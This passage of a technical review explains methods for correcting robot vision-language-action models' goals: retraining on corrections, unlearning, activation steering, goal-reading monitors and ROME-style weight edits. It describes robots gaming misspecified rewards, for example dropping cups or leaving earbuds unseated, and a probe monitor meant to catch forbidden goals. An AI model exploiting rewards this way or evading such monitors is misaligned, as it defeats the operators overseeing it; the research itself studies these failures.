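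It relies on a value function, a second network that estimates how many steps the robot still needs to finish. Every step costs 1, and a failed run ends with a large penalty. The program scores a short stretch of actions by its advantage:

A = rewards during the stretch + V(end) − V(start)

If the robot starts 50 steps from success, V is −50. If ten steps later V is −35, the advantage is −10 − 35 + 50 = 5, because the robot made fifteen steps' worth of progress in ten. If V has only risen to −45, the advantage is −5. The program then adds "Advantage: positive" to the model's text input if the advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" if it doesn't. Human corrections always get the positive label. The model trains on both kinds of example. When the robot is deployed, the program always supplies the positive label, and the model produces the sort of action that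 went with that label in training.

RECAP more than doubled successful runs per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved failures, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations alone. For assembling boxes, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. The company was testing its own product, but it openly acknowledges the limits of takeovers. They disrupt the run, their quality varies even among experts, and they cannot teach a robot to be slightly faster. Takeovers mainly fix large mistakes, and the robot makes the remaining improvements through its own practice.

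Nearly all of this training improved the robot's competence without changing its goal, which was to make espresso both before and after. One experiment comes closer to changing a goal, because the robot could already fold a T-shirt and the training changed the result it folded towards. It had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier version often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no takeovers and no new demonstrations, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

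The test covered one shirt in one starting position, so it is hard to tell whether the robot acquired a general preference for collars facing up. RECAP also discovers new behaviour only through random variation in the robot's actions and through takeovers, so without takeovers the robot must already have produced some correct folds. If an arm had never taken a cup to the sink, RECAP would have no correct behaviour to reinforce, and the owner would have to steer the arm for at least the first few cups.

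### Practising only the steps that fail

A long task can fail because of one weak step. If a robot completes three steps with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.3, it finishes the task 27 per cent of the time. Raising the lowest probability to 0.9 increases that to 81 per cent. Su, Yang and colleagues built PARTS, a system that practises only these weak steps (*From Pretraining to Proficiency*, 2026).

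They fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations and then froze its weights. For each weak step, a small additional network learns a correction to the command:

a = a_base + B·M·u

Here u is the additional network's output, which lies between −1 and 1. M selects which movements it may affect, and B limits the size of the change. A person identifies the weak steps and specifies where each begins, which movements to correct and what counts as success. Coding agents (Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra) then write programs that switch the corrections on and off, judge the outcome and reset the scene. Nobody steers the robot during practice, though people still perform some resets and, in one task, check the success labels.

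In that task, a two-armed robot put earbuds into their charging case. In another, it sorted LEGO bricks that were smaller than those in its demonstrations, so its gripper often did not close far enough. Correcting only the gripper raised the share of bricks sorted from 54 to 82 per cent after 17 minutes of practice. A single-armed robot moved a cable from one router to another, and its success rate rose from 50 to 95 per cent after 29 minutes. The paper's headline result for the two-armed robot, a rise from 32 to 61 per cent, appears to average two different measures, the share of earbud runs completed and the share of bricks sorted. The paper reports a fourfold increase in completed earbud runs, and a rise from about 10 to 40 per cent would fit both that and the headline result. Each method had only 20 test runs per task.

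PARTS doesn't correct goals, and its design makes correcting them difficult because the frozen controller still determines where the bricks go. If B allows a shift of one centimetre, the additional network can guide an earbud into its slot but cannot redirect a cup from the stove to the sink. The same limit makes the correction unusually local, because outside the chosen steps the robot runs exactly the controller it had before.

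*SEES* (2026) automates the choice of what to practise. The system tracks which elementary skills fail most often and, without new demonstrations, updates small sets of added weights, each shared by a family of related skills.

### Corrections that a model proposes

A recording of a failure contains what the robot did but not what it should have done. People usually supply the missing action. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, generate it with networks trained on about a million samples from videos of people handling objects, and then adapted to the robot. Their method, Dynamics-Guided Action Correction, works as follows:

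1. Take a moment from a failed run and look for a similar moment, with similar progress, in the successful runs. If none is close enough, skip it.
2. Generate several candidate actions that blend what the controller would do now with what it would do in the successful case.
3. Predict the result of each candidate with a dynamics model, and score the predicted results with a value model.
4. Use the candidate with the highest score as the corrected action in training.

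Each task began with 25 demonstrations, followed by two rounds of 20 attempts. Across seven real tasks on two robots, the average success rate rose from 40 to 81 per cent. People reset the scenes and labelled each run a success or failure, but never demonstrated a correction.

The group also carried out the proposed actions directly from 30 failed situations. The top-ranked candidate led to recovery in 19 cases, the middle one in 10 and the lowest in 1, so the ranking helps predict which corrections will work. The choice of candidate also affects training. On five of the tasks, the success rate was 62.7 per cent after training with no corrections and 85.3 per cent with the highest-scoring candidates, but randomly chosen candidates lowered it to 52.0 per cent, evidently because bad corrections can be worse than none.

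The method works best on runs that came close to succeeding. In a sample of 37 failed runs, it produced usable corrections for all 14 that had strayed only slightly and for 10 of the 15 that had strayed further. It also accepted some corrections in 3 of the other 8 runs, which nobody could have saved, because its checks did not always detect that the damage was permanent.

This again makes the robot better at reaching a result that it already reaches some of the time. If the owner relabelled every delivery to the stove as a failure, the program would search the successful runs for a similar moment that led to a delivery to the sink, and find none. If she steered a few deliveries to the sink herself, the program would have examples to start from, and the method might then extend the new destination to other situations. Chen and colleagues did not test such a change.

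### What retraining can damage

Fine-tuning can unintentionally damage a robot's other skills, since many weights affect several skills. Su and colleagues observed this in a rival method, EXPO-FT, which kept updating the main network while the robot practised the whole task. With the same amount of robot time, and without the human takeovers it normally uses, EXPO-FT produced a controller that performed worse than the one it started from. The training sometimes made the robot worse at unplugging the cable, which it had previously done reliably.

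*Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (Mitra, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that π0.5 did worse at one task when it was fine-tuned on a second task at the same time. The fine-tuning used LoRA, a standard method that keeps the original weights W and learns a small addition BA, where A and B are narrow matrices, so that the new weights are W + BA. After training only on placing a marker in a mug, the robot succeeded in 62.5 per cent of 40 trials. After training on that task together with placing a cube in a bowl, it placed the marker successfully in only 37.5 per cent. Its success rate at picking up a mug, which was in neither set of training data, fell from 42.5 per cent to zero. Some of the loss may come from dividing the same amount of training between two tasks.

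How badly VLAs forget is hard to express in one number because it depends on the retraining method and on which skills researchers retest. The main results for RECAP, PARTS and Dynamics-Guided Action Correction cover the tasks the robots practised, so a robot could lose an unrelated skill without lowering those results.

The old behaviour can also return in situations that the new data do not cover. If an owner corrects her robot arm by day, with white cups, the corrections may not change what it does at night with a glass. In Mitra's experiments, the marker robot's success rate fell from 62.5 to 22.5 per cent when the researchers changed the form of the objects, and to 30 per cent when they added distracting ones. Those robots were learning a task rather than unlearning one, but a corrected destination is likely to be just as fragile. Su and colleagues had this problem on a small scale.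 To save time, they restarted the earbud insertions from almost the same pose, and the learned corrections could then fail in poses that the robot reached by itself. Training new correction networks on all the successes so far and a sample of the failures helped.

If the correction is a new reward, the robot may find an unintended way to earn it. An arm rewarded whenever no cup is on the stove may learn to drop cups on the floor or never let go of them. A reward for cups in the sink is better, but a person or a program has to judge whether they are there. In the PARTS experiments, the automatic judge could not distinguish an earbud lying on top of its case from one properly in its slot, so a person checked the labels. Without that check, training could have rewarded the robot for leaving earbuds on top. Even a correct judgement can reward the wrong thing if it comes too early. A robot rewarded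 for picking up an earbud may hold it at an angle that makes insertion impossible, so Su and colleagues defined success at one step as readiness for the next.

Any method that selects the highest-scoring option also tends to favor options whose scores are too high by mistake. Chen and colleagues found that the estimated advantages of their corrected actions mostly stayed within the range seen in successful runs. They acknowledge this is weak evidence, because they had used the same models to choose the corrections, and they rely on the 30 direct trials instead.

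### Keeping the old skills

The most direct protection is replay, which means mixing old data into the new training:

total error = error on corrections + λ × error on old data

The number λ sets how much the old skills count. The two-weight coin robot needed this mixture to find the right weights. DAgger always includes replay because it never discards data. RECAP also reuses everything collected for a task. It begins each round from the original pre-trained network instead of the latest version, because Amin and colleagues found that this avoided a gradual drift. The owner of the cup arm would replay the data on plates, grips and careful carrying, but not the arrivals at the stove. Replay does not always preserve old skills. Mitra's robot got worse at the marker task even though all the marker demonstrations were still in its training data.

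When the old data are unavailable, an engineer can merge the old and the retrained weights:

W_merged = (1 − α)·W_old + α·W_new

With α at 0 the robot keeps its old controller, and with α at 1 it runs the retrained one. The engineer tries several values in between and tests each on both old and new tasks. This takes almost no computation, and in large networks an intermediate value can retain much of the performance on both, provided the two sets of weights are not far apart. This isn't guaranteed, as the coin robot shows. It began with weights of 0.5 on the coin and 0.5 on the wall, and retraining on the new run alone changed them to 0.5 and 0. Halfway between, the weights are 0.5 and 0.25. With coin and wall both at 10, the merged robot heads for 7.5, and with the coin at 0 and the wall still at 10, it heads for 2.5. It misses the coin by 2.5 in both cases, and no other α removes the error,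 because both controllers have the same wrong weight on the coin.

Merging the old and retrained networks is also a doubtful way to correct a goal. A compromise between the two is acceptable when an engineer wants an arm to keep an old skill and gain a new one. But an owner who wants the arm to stop putting cups on the stove wants the old goal removed, and any move back towards the old weights may restore some of it.

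Another approach is to change fewer weights. Mitra and colleagues look for the attention heads most relevant to a task. A head is one of several parallel units that carry out attention within a layer, and the part of π0.5 they studied has 18 layers with 8 heads each. They run the unchanged network on 20 demonstrations and record each head's activations. For each head and each moment in a demonstration, they find the moments in other demonstrations when the head's activations were most similar, average the actions taken at those moments, and compare that average with the action taken at the original moment. If the two are close, the head has similar activations in situations that call for similar movements. They choose the 20 heads with the closest matches and fine-tune only those heads and the non-attention weights in the same layers.

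| Task | π0, usual LoRA | π0, selected heads | π0.5, usual LoRA | π0.5, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker in mug | 75% | 80% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Press button hard | 45% | 75% | 90% | 85% |
| Pick up cube | 75% | 90% | 70% | 77.5% |
| Cube in bowl | 60% | 85% | 65% | 80% |
| Push cup to bowl | 10% | 17.5% | 20% | 27.5% |

The selective version did better in nine of the ten comparisons while training about 4 per cent as many weights. It also preserved more of the robot's ability on tasks it had not practised. After training on the marker alone, the robot picked up a mug in 65 per cent of trials, against 42.5 per cent with the usual method. When Mitra's group trained on two tasks and gave each task its own heads, the robot succeeded in 45 per cent of trials with the marker and 65 per cent with the cube, compared with 37.5 per cent on both for LoRA.

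The heads only partly explain the success, however. Fine-tuning them without the accompanying arithmetic gave 10 per cent success on the marker task, instead of 80. The selection still matters, since heads picked by one rival procedure gave only 15 per cent. Correcting a goal poses a further difficulty, because the procedure selects heads that are useful for the demonstrated movements. An arm carries a cup to the sink and to the stove in much the same way, so the selected heads may be those for carrying rather than those that determine the destination.

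### Making a VLA unlearn a behaviour

Retraining on corrections adds a new behaviour and relies on it to displace the old one. Machine unlearning tries to remove the old one deliberately. In a common form, training minimises

error on behaviour to keep − μ × error on behaviour to forget

The minus sign rewards the network for failing to reproduce the unwanted examples, so the cup arm would become less and less likely to repeat the demonstrated deliveries to the stove. But the formula doesn't specify where the cup should go instead. Throwing it across the kitchen lowers the probability of a delivery to the stove as effectively as putting it in the sink. Examples of the right destination avoid this problem, which is a good reason to include them in any attempt at unlearning. The second term can also grow without limit, so an engineer has to stop the training or cap that term before it damages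 the rest of the network. Unlearning can also disrupt movements the owner wants to keep, such as putting saucepans on the stove, because they share most of their weights with the ones she wants to remove.

The folded T-shirt is a measured case of a large VLA dropping an unwanted behaviour, though the network may still be able to produce it. RECAP keeps bad attempts in the training data and trains the network to reproduce them after the words "Advantage: negative". A robot that folds the collar correctly 97 per cent of the time with the positive label has probably kept the wrong fold as well, and might produce it if given the negative one. PARTS keeps the earlier behaviour in full, because switching off the additional network immediately restores the frozen controller. This makes a mistaken correction easy to undo, but an owner who wants the old behaviour gone permanently would need to remove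 it from the weights themselves.

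## Changing the goal through activations

An engineer can change a network's activations while the robot is working instead of retraining the weights. This takes little new data, it affects the next movement, and switching it off restores the old controller exactly. The hard part is finding the activations that encode the goal and changing them before the rest of the network uses them.

### Patching and steering

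Activation patching shows which activations matter. For a kitchen arm that follows its instructions at least some of the time, it would work like this:

1. Run the network on a scene with the instruction "put the cup in the sink" and record the activations in one layer.
2. Run it on the same scene with "put the cup on the stove".
3. During this second run, replace the activations of certain tokens in that layer with the recorded ones, and let the later layers compute as usual.
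4. Look at the movement that comes out. If the arm now turns towards the sink, the replaced activations carry information that determines the destination.

Patching needs a matching recording for every moment of the run. Steering uses averages that the engineer has worked out beforehand:

h′ = h + β(μ_new − μ_old)

Here h is the current activation vector, μ_new is the average vector from runs with the new goal, μ_old is the average from runs with the old one, and β sets the strength of the change. The difference μ_new − μ_old is the steering vector.

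Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for the sink and −1 for the stove, and the second is the height of the cup in metres. If the activations average (1, 0.3) over sink runs and (−1, 0.3) over stove runs, the steering vector is the difference, (2, 0). When the arm is holding a cup at 0.5 metres on its way to the stove, h is (−1, 0.5). Steering with β at 1 gives (1, 0.5), which changes the destination and keeps the height correct. Patching in a recording from a sink run, taken when the cup was at 0.3 metres, would give (1, 0.3), a height 20 centimetres too low.

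Steering can introduce the same error. If cups were lower on average in the sink runs, say at 0.1 metres, the vector becomes (2, −0.2) and again changes the height to 0.3. The engineer can avoid this by running the network twice on each image, once with each instruction, and averaging the differences, because the height is then the same within each pair. She also has to choose β by trial. With β = 0.25, the first activation only reaches −0.5, and with β = 3 it reaches 5, a value the later layers never received in training.

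### A maze network with a movable target

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried both techniques on a network that Langosco's group had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to these two places diverged, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Three distances measured in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the team controlled for the length of the path.

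About halfway through, this network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768. The researchers looked at the grids and found eleven channels with high values wherever the cheese was. They then copied the values in these channels from one maze into another. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

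Next they set one activation in one of these channels to 5.5. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct path to the chosen square. Over all squares in 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. On a ten-step path, a mean of 0.647 gives the network a 1.3 per cent chance of following the path exactly, and 0.695 gives 2.6 per cent, though it may also arrive after a detour. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right. Real cheese attracted the network more strongly than any edit, so other parts of the network must also encode the cheese's position.

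The team also built steering vectors. They made a "cheese vector" by taking the network's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector during a run made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top right corner strengthened the network's tendency to go there, while subtracting it had no effect.

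Moving the target in this way may not change the goal. The eleven channels may only record where the cheese is, and Mini and colleagues observe that subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. A programmer could likewise get cups into the sink by giving the kitchen arm a false position for the stove, but the arm would then put saucepans in the sink too, whereas changing `cup_target` would move only the cups.

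A course project on the same network, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, found channels in the last convolutional layer that indicate which way to go. When the cheese was outside the familiar region, these channels often indicated the route to the top right instead of the route to the cheese. The choice between the two targets therefore probably happens somewhere between the eleven cheese channels and these later channels.

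### Retargeting the search

A planner can find a route to any target, so changing the target's coordinates is enough to correct it. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposed correcting trained AI systems the same way, a strategy he called "Just Retarget the Search". An engineer would find the network's internal concept of what people want and the internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal, then make the concept the goal of that search.

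The proposal assumes that training gives the network an internal concept that matches the intended target, such as what the user intends, and a general-purpose search process that works for any target it receives. If both assumptions hold, the engineer no longer has to worry that training has produced the wrong goal, because she sets the goal directly, though she still has to choose it correctly. Wentworth accepts that either assumption could fail and doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

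The debate over Wentworth's post was mostly about the second assumption. Critics argued that general search is slow, so training will favour shortcuts that suit one goal. The chess program Stockfish, for example, searches through possible moves using rules for judging who is winning. If somebody retargeted it to have as many pawns as possible, those rules and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help. The reply was that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for instance, straight-line distance is a useful guide for getting between any two points.

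The maze network is some evidence for each side. Its target could be moved, so part of the network works for more than one destination. But it was harder to send to places away from the top right, as one would expect if it had learned shortcuts to that area. A VLA trained on demonstrations has less need for search, since it can copy movements without comparing plans. If it doesn't search, steering can only switch it between behaviors it has already learned.

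### Forbidden tasks in OpenVLA

Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, looked for the goal representation inside a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Goal. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, and only the instruction determines which task the robot should do. At every step, their program checked the completion conditions of all ten tasks. The first condition to hold for five steps counted as the goal the robot had carried out, and a run that completed no task counted as a stall.

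With plain instructions, OpenVLA succeeded in 78 per cent of 352 runs. When told not to do a task, in phrasings such as "do not" and "never", it did the task anyway in 95 of 120 runs (79 per cent) and stalled in the other 25. It stalled about as often with plain instructions, so the stalls are not evidence of obedience. In 92 pairs of runs with the same task and starting position, it did the task 76 times when forbidden and 81 times when asked, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the ten instructions used in fine-tuning contained a negation.

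OpenVLA's activations encode the word "not". A linear probe distinguished it from a neutral word of the same length with 100 per cent accuracy in layer 4 and 76 per cent in layer 28. But a second probe, trained to read the goal, gave nearly the same output for the instructions "X", "not X" and "please X", so the word barely changes the goal the network forms.

Changing the instruction during a run worked better, though not well. The robot switched to the new task in 35 per cent of 285 runs, completed some other task in 23 runs and stalled in 163. Success depended heavily on the tasks, as the robot switched in all 24 runs for one change of task and in none for another.

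### How the goal moves between tokens

OpenVLA's layers first process the image and the instruction. The network then produces a movement as a series of tokens, each standing for one number, such as how far to move sideways. It produces the first action token from the last token of the prompt, then takes that action token as input to produce the second, and so on.

Srivastava and Aqlan patched different groups of tokens and measured the effect on the first action token with

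ρ = (LD − LD_old) / (LD_new − LD_old)

LD is the network's score for the new task's action token minus its score for the old task's action token. LD_old and LD_new are the values of LD with the old and new instructions and no patch, so ρ is 0 if a patch does nothing and 1 if it works as well as typing the new instruction. When the instruction's tokens were patched, ρ was 0.94 in layer 8, 0.69 in layer 12 and 0.18 from layer 16 onward. When the last prompt token was patched, ρ was 0.04 in layer 8 and 0.77 from layer 16 onward. Attention therefore carries the goal from the instruction's tokens to the last prompt token, from which the network produces a movement, between layers 12 and 16.

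The researchers next tried to make the robot do a different task by editing activations throughout a run:

| Edit | Layer | Runs redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on the instruction tokens | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Fixed vectors on the instruction tokens | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Patch on the prompt only, before the first action token | 16 | 0 of 36 |
| Fixed vectors from averages over whole runs | 12 to 20 | 0 of 68 |
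| Fixed vectors from the same images under two instructions | 12 to 20 | 0 of 54 |
| Patch on every action token | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Patch on every action token | 24 | 15 of 18 |

Edits in layer 8 work because the goal is still in the instruction tokens, and every later step that uses those tokens gets the new goal. By layer 16, the last prompt token has its own copy of the goal. Patching that copy changed the first number of the movement almost completely (0.95 on a scale like that of ρ) but barely changed the other five numbers measured (at most 0.04). An arm edited like this might move sideways towards the sink while still reaching forward and down for the stove.

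Patching all the text in layer 16 doesn't help either, because each new action token starts at the first layer and is computed partly from the old instruction, which is unchanged in the layers below 16. To change the whole movement at layer 16, the researchers had to patch every action token as the network produced it.

This does not fully explain why the fixed vectors failed, since some of them also acted on every action token. In tests on single images, the best of these moved each number between 47 and 100 per cent of the way to its new value, yet no run reached the other goal. The late layers probably hold the movement for the current moment, which depends on where the arm and the objects are, so an average from other runs is too imprecise. The task stays the same throughout a run, so a fixed vector can represent it.

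The most successful edit, patching every action token, is also the least practical. It requires a second copy of the network running at the same time with the new instruction, and an engineer who has an instruction that works can type it instead. The edit succeeds 83 per cent of the time, about as often as OpenVLA does with ordinary instructions. Fixed vectors in layer 8 don't need a second copy, but Srivastava and Aqlan calculated them from pairs of instructions with equal numbers of tokens, and the network had trained on both tasks in each pair.

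Most of the edits were also tested in only 18 runs, drawn from three pairs of tasks, and a result of 0 out of 18 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18 per cent. All the work was on one VLA in one simulated scene.

Grant and colleagues found a similar division in π0.5. They overwrote all 50 action tokens in two late layers of its action expert with activations from another task. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 runs, the resulting movements were closer to those of the other task. On a real arm, the copied activations overrode the instruction in all 26 trials of one set-up and 18 of 26 in another. Their tests with moved objects showed that the copied activations transferred a location. The choice of task seems to come from the vision-language part. When the instruction was empty, copying in that part's activations from normal runs raised success from 6 to 80 per cent on LIBERO-Goal and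 from 22 to 70 per cent on LIBERO-Object.

The layer and tokens to edit have to be found again for each design. The same copying into the action expert had much less effect on two other VLAs. Their movements were closer to the copied task only 52.1 per cent of the time for SmolVLA and 57.0 per cent for GR00T N1.5. At 50 per cent, the movements would have been closer to each task equally often.

### Reading the goal as an alarm

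If a probe can read the robot's goal, a program can check whether the operator has allowed it and stop the robot if not. Srivastava and Aqlan built such a monitor. At each step, it subtracts the log probability of the most likely permitted goal from that of the most likely forbidden one. It raises an alarm if the difference stays above a threshold for ten steps. They set the threshold so that about one in ten acceptable runs would trigger a false alarm.

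With negated instructions, the monitor caught all 95 runs in which OpenVLA did the forbidden task, but it also flagged all 25 stalls. The probe was detecting the task named in the instruction, so a rule that searched for the word "not" would have done as well. An ordinary failure detector, based on how uncertain the network was about its actions, flagged only 21 per cent of the forbidden runs, because it detects when a robot is struggling and these robots were doing the wrong task competently.

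The monitor was more useful when the instruction changed during a run. It flagged 88 per cent of the runs that did not follow the change and 13 per cent of those that did. Because some changes of task nearly always failed, the researchers also compared runs with the same change. In these comparisons, the monitor gave a run that did not follow the new instruction a higher score than one that did with probability 0.88, where guessing would give 0.5. A probe trained to predict success reached 0.74, and the uncertainty measure 0.59. However, a probe that used only the camera image and the words of the instruction, without OpenVLA's activations, reached 0.87. The results therefore support checking a robot's apparent goal against its instructions, but not the claim that this requires access to the network's activations.

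### Steering the manner of a movement

Most work on steering robots has left the task alone and changed how the robot does it. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the fact that part of each layer computes a sum

f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

in which each w is a fixed vector stored in the weights and each f is an activation that depends on the input. They found out which words each w makes most probable, grouped the vectors associated with words such as "fast", "slow" and "up", and set the corresponding activations to a fixed number while the robot ran. This requires no recordings of the robot at all.

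In simulation, the "fast" groups made OpenVLA's gripper move 27.73 per cent further on average than the "slow" groups. On a real arm running π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens, the "low" group gave the lowest paths and the "slow" group the smallest steps. The "high" and "fast" groups made little difference. None of these edits changed the robot's goal. In the speed test on the real arm, the arm carried out the unsteered movements while the researchers measured the ones the steered network proposed, so the test does not show how a slowed arm would behave in a closed loop.

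A fixed setting acts even when the robot is already behaving as it should. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, correct only what is out of range. A linear probe estimates a feature, such as the gripper's height, as W·x + b, where x is the average activation vector over all tokens in a layer. If the estimate exceeds a limit, their program adds to every token the smallest vector that brings it back:

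u = (limit − estimate) × W / ‖W‖²

If W is (3, 4), the estimate is 30 centimetres and the limit is 25, then u is −5 × (3, 4)/25, or (−0.6, −0.8). The dot product of W and u is −5, the correction needed. When the estimate is below the limit, u is zero. The method kept π0.5 within set limits more often, in simulation and on a real robot, without harming its performance on tasks, and added only about 1 per cent to the computing time.

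Changing the goal through activations depends on how well a probe can read the feature, which varies between networks. In a conference abstract, Buurmeijer and colleagues describe OpenVLA's action features as hard to separate with a linear probe, but in the longer paper they report usable information in both kinds of VLA they studied. Even a readable feature may be hard to steer along a straight line. One alternative is to learn how the distribution of activations differs between two behaviours, so that each activation gets its own shift instead of a fixed vector.

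### Steering towards success

Other methods try to make the robot succeed more often at the task it already has. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* describes a filter built from a few successful and failed runs. The filter keeps activation patterns typical of success and weakens the rest. The average success rate rose by about 20 percentage points in simulation and 40 on real robots. Failures looked alike across tasks, but successes were mostly task-specific. This suggests that a filter built for one task usually won't capture how to do another.

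WA-LQR, the method in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026), uses feedback. It is named after the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control-engineering tool that weighs the remaining error against the size of the correction. WA-LQR made two world-action models, Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, more robust to camera changes, gripper changes and image noise. Tests of the activations had correctly predicted that a third model, LingBot-VA, would be hard to steer.

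Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results in *RoboIRS*. They used 15 simulated tasks with new backgrounds or rearranged objects, which π0.5 completed only some of the time. For each task, they recorded up to ten successes and ten failures, trained linear classifiers to distinguish them using the model's activations, and used the classifiers' weights as steering vectors. Steering raised average success from 44.4 to 66.2 per cent, compared with 44.0 per cent for a random vector. On two real tasks, removing a memory module from a circuit board and pulling out a USB connector, steering raised average success from 18 to 38 per cent.

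In 5 of the 12 tasks that improved, Lei and colleagues got the better result by adding the classifiers' weights rather than subtracting them, even though the weights point towards failure. A direction that predicts failure evidently need not cause it. They therefore had to find both the sign and the strength by experiment, which took 100 trial runs per task for a single sign.

### Steering the choice of object

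In one of those 15 tasks, steering came close to correcting the robot's goal. π0.5 was told to fetch alphabet soup, but it often took the butter after the researchers swapped the objects' positions. With steering it usually took the soup, and its success rate rose from 39.3 to 90 per cent. The vector corrected this particular mistake but did not teach the robot to fetch soup in general. In another version of the task, where π0.5 confused the soup with salad dressing, the same vector lowered the success rate from about 59 to 46 per cent.

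Grant and colleagues report that two other groups, both working with real robots, changed which object π0.5 picked. Buurmeijer's group used their linear controller. Swann's group gave π0.5 an empty instruction and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Turning individual features up or down influenced the robot's choice. Since the instruction was empty, this shows that a feature can supply a missing goal, which is easier than overriding one the network already has.

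Sparse autoencoders also have to preserve fine detail. Grant and colleagues trained one on activations averaged over π0.5's 50 action tokens. Its reconstruction captured more than 95 per cent of the variation, but when they fed it back into the network, the success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent.

For the cup arm, the OpenVLA results suggest editing the instruction tokens in an early layer, using a vector made from "stove" and "sink" instructions on the same images. This could work if the arm already goes to the sink under some instruction or in some scenes. If it never does, μ_new can't be calculated. The program has to add the vector at every step for as long as the owner wants cups in the sink. Mini and colleagues point out that adding a constant vector is equivalent to giving the layer an extra bias, a stored value that it adds to its result. An engineer who is satisfied with the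 correction could therefore write it into the network permanently.

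## Editing weights without retraining

Besides adding a steering vector to a layer's bias, an engineer can change the weight matrices by calculating new values instead of training the network on corrected examples. Most research on such edits concerns language models, where they are usually used to correct facts.

### A layer as a store of facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. In one of the paper's examples, ROME edits a language model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle.

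Besides attention, each transformer layer contains a small network that processes one token at a time. Its last step multiplies a vector k by a weight matrix W. Meng's group treats this step as a store of pairs. The vector k is the key, which identifies the subject, and the product Wk is the value, which carries what the network recalls about it. An edit has three steps:

1. **Find the key.** Run the network on the subject's name after 50 short random pieces of text, and average the vectors k at the name's last token. This average is k\*.
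2. **Find the new value.** Search for a vector v\* that makes the network answer "Paris" when it replaces the step's output. A penalty discourages changes to how the network completes "Space Needle is a". The search adjusts v\* and leaves the weights alone.
3. **Write the pair into the matrix.** Replace W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Λ is the difference between the new and old values, scaled so that Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use. Meng's group estimated C from Wikipedia text. Including C in the calculation reduces the change along directions that other keys use. The change has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

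Suppose the kitchen arm had such a store, with a value of −1 for the stove and 1 for the sink. The key for a cup is (1, 0), the key for a saucepan is (1, 1), and W = (−1, 0) sends both to the stove. The owner wants only the cups to go to the sink. Adding 2 × (1, 0) to W gives (1, 0), which sends the saucepans to the sink too, because the keys overlap. With C calculated from both keys, C⁻¹k\* is (1, −1) and the formula gives Ŵ = (1, −2), which sends cups to the sink with a value of 1 and keeps saucepans going to the stove with a value of −1.

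This store can hold only two independent pairs. If it also held a plate with key (0, 1) and value 0, the new matrix would give the plate −2. Including the plate in C gives Ŵ = (1, −1) instead, which spreads the error across both objects, so saucepans get 0 and plates get −1. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but they also hold many facts.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for essentially every original prompt and for 96.4 per cent of rephrased ones. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the old answer was more probable 75.4 per cent of the time, against 78.1 per cent before the edit. Fine-tuning one layer on the same facts lowered that figure to 40.4 per cent. ROME changes one fact at a time and in one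 direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Meng's group regards it as a tool for studying how networks store facts, not as a practical way to correct them on a large scale.

### Where to make the edit

Meng's group chose which layer to edit by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's name until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations one location at a time. Restoring the middle layers at the name's last token did the most to recover the answer, so they made the edit there.

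The edits worked, but apparently not because tracing had found the right place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing for each of 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well ROME worked, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. Tracing helped most in an artificial version of the task, where the edited model had to recall a fact from a name obscured by noise, but even there it explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that layers add information to a running total, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute.

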